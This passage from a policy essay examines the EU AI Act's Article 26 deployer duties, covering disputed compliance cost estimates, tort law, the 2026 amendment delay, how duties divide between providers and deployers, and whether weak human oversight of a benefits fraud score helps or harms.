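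The cost figures are much weaker than this argument. Many of them are based on a study that the European Commission published in April 2021. The think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote it, according to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission Estimates AI Regulation Compliance to Cost 17%*. The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to estimate that the Act would cost European businesses €31 billion over five years. CEPS rejected this estimate in *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

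A later figure comes from the European Commission's *Simpler Digital Rules to Help EU Businesses Grow* (2025), which promoted the package that included the AI Act amendment.

| Figure | Origin | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of AI investment | The 2021 study | High-risk systems in companies that don't yet meet any of the requirements |
| €31 billion over five years | Center for Data Innovation | Apparently 17% of all AI investment, including systems that are not high-risk |
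| €193,000–330,000 to set up, plus €71,400 a year | The 2021 study | A new quality management system, which only providers need |
| Up to €5 billion saved by 2029 | European Commission | Administrative costs under the whole package, including rules on data |

The 2021 study assumed that 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. If those systems also account for 10% of investment, the €31 billion falls to about €3 billion, and it falls further because many companies already do some of what the Act requires. CEPS acknowledges that its estimates could be too high or too low. Years later, The Parliament Magazine still used the €31 billion figure in its headline *€31bn Cost on Europe's Innovators*.

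The estimate of up to €400,000 for a small business has a similar problem. CEPS thinks the Center for Data Innovation added the highest set-up cost to a year's maintenance. Ben Mueller, who wrote the Center's report, defended including quality management. Commission staff replied that most companies developing AI already have a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021). Either way, a deployer that only uses a finished product doesn't need one.

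None of these figures gives the separate cost of Article 26, which matters most for the benefits office. The largest expense would probably be caseworkers' time. The office decides about 79,000 files a year, and one in five has a high score. If caseworkers spent 10 minutes on each high-scoring file instead of 25, the office would save almost 4,000 hours, the working time of nearly three of its 12 caseworkers. Written policies and training certificates cost much less. An office under financial pressure therefore has a reason to keep the paperwork and cut back on checking, and the duties would then prove little.

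#### Would ordinary liability be enough?

*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) presents the most careful case against the deployer duties. The Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned the study, and the German AI Association supported it. It includes 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. One interviewee, whose industrial company has more than 4,000 applications, expected an "insane administrative effort" because almost everything would soon be an AI system. However, Article 26 applies only to high-risk systems, which may be a small part of the 4,000.

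Hacker and his co-authors question what the monitoring duty adds to tort law, the law on compensation for harm. Tort law already requires people who use a potentially harmful product to take reasonable precautions, which can include monitoring it and stopping its use. Tort law also covers all AI systems, adapts to the circumstances and draws on decades of case law. In 2013, for example, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

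No public agency enforces tort law, and for many claimants this is a serious gap. Someone who loses €400 in benefits is unlikely to sue, and may not know that an AI system's score played any part. If she does sue, she'll need the logs. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the benefits office to keep them, and to tell the provider and the market surveillance authority about certain risks before anyone has won a case.

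### The dispute over the 2026 amendment

The German AI Association welcomed the proposed amendment as a necessary step to reduce disproportionate burdens on smaller companies, but wanted further changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and calls the adopted changes "more cosmetic than real". She is largely right about deployers, because the amendment delays Article 26 without changing its text.

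Defenders of the Act object to the delay and to the exemption for older systems. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes several who spoke shortly before the amendment passed, including Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament. Lagodinsky expected a rush to beat the deadline, especially with the riskiest systems, because those have the most obligations.

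Critics of the amendment also point to lobbying. According to an analysis that Soares cites, business groups accounted for 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations for 16%. This imbalance is a good reason to examine the claimed benefits closely, but it doesn't show that any particular change was wrong. The Jacques Delors Centre calls the savings estimates behind the package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

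Supporters of the delay can reply that the technical standards were late and that people still have rights under data protection and discrimination law. The missing standards justify a delay for providers much better than for deployers, who don't need a technical standard to give a caseworker more time.

### Should the provider carry the main duty?

There are also arguments for shifting responsibility towards the provider. Hacker and his co-authors doubt that deployers always know more than providers about a system in operation, and think that providers are sometimes better placed to control it. The municipality can't inspect the model behind the fraud score, and its caseworkers see only their own cases. Suppose a fault affects one file in 2,000. A small municipality with 4,000 files a year would meet it about twice a year and might see no pattern. A provider with 40 such customers could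 see about 80 cases a year.

But the provider will see those cases only if its customers notice and report them. It doesn't know that the benefits office has doubled its caseload, or that a manager discourages overrides. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier see this as a weakness of the Act's focus on providers.

Relying mainly on providers also means relying on how the Act checks them. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that technical standards and conformity assessments, which establish whether a system meets the Act's requirements, could shift regulatory power to private actors.

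It makes more sense to assign each duty to the organisation that can fix the problem. The provider should correct a score that penalises people for moving house, and the municipality should reduce a caseload that leaves caseworkers no time to notice the error. Duties are harder to divide when a system keeps learning during use, because the provider may still be changing the product while caseworkers rely on it. Laux would give developers some oversight duties for these systems, case by case.

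### Is a weak safeguard better than none?

Green objects that the safeguard encourages agencies to use systems they would otherwise have avoided. Without that effect, it would be worth having even if it caught only a few errors, provided it added no others. To some extent, lawmakers intend this encouragement. In-Mind's *Human Oversight of AI* explains that the Act relies on human oversight to help build trust, which should in turn lead more organisations to adopt AI.

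Whether the reassurance does more harm than good depends on what the system replaces. Suppose the benefits office already uses the fraud score on 10,000 files, and Overseer A reduces wrong decisions from 100 to 90 per 1,000, preventing 100 in total. Suppose her oversight also reassures the council, which extends the score to housing benefit, where caseworkers working alone make only 60 wrong decisions per 1,000. If the score and its overseer make 90 there too, every 1,000 additional files bring 30 more wrong decisions. After about 3,300 files, the extension has caused as many wrong decisions as her oversight prevented.

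If the housing caseworkers had made 120 wrong decisions per 1,000 without the score, the council would have got better results by using it, even if it had poor reasons for its confidence in the score. So reassurance does harm when it leads organisations to use a system for decisions that people would have made better without it. Nobody in these debates has measured how often that happens.

An organisation can keep a weak safeguard without presenting it as a strong one. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation: the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. Its example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to assess the risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool.

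Under such a presumption, the council would have to consider the fraud score as though nobody checked it, unless the benefits office could show what the caseworker's checks achieve. The office could still have her check every high score, but her signature alone would not count as a safeguard. A test result showing that caseworkers caught 48 of 120 wrong scores would reassure the council less than a statement that a trained caseworker reviews every case, but it would be a better basis for deciding about housing benefit.
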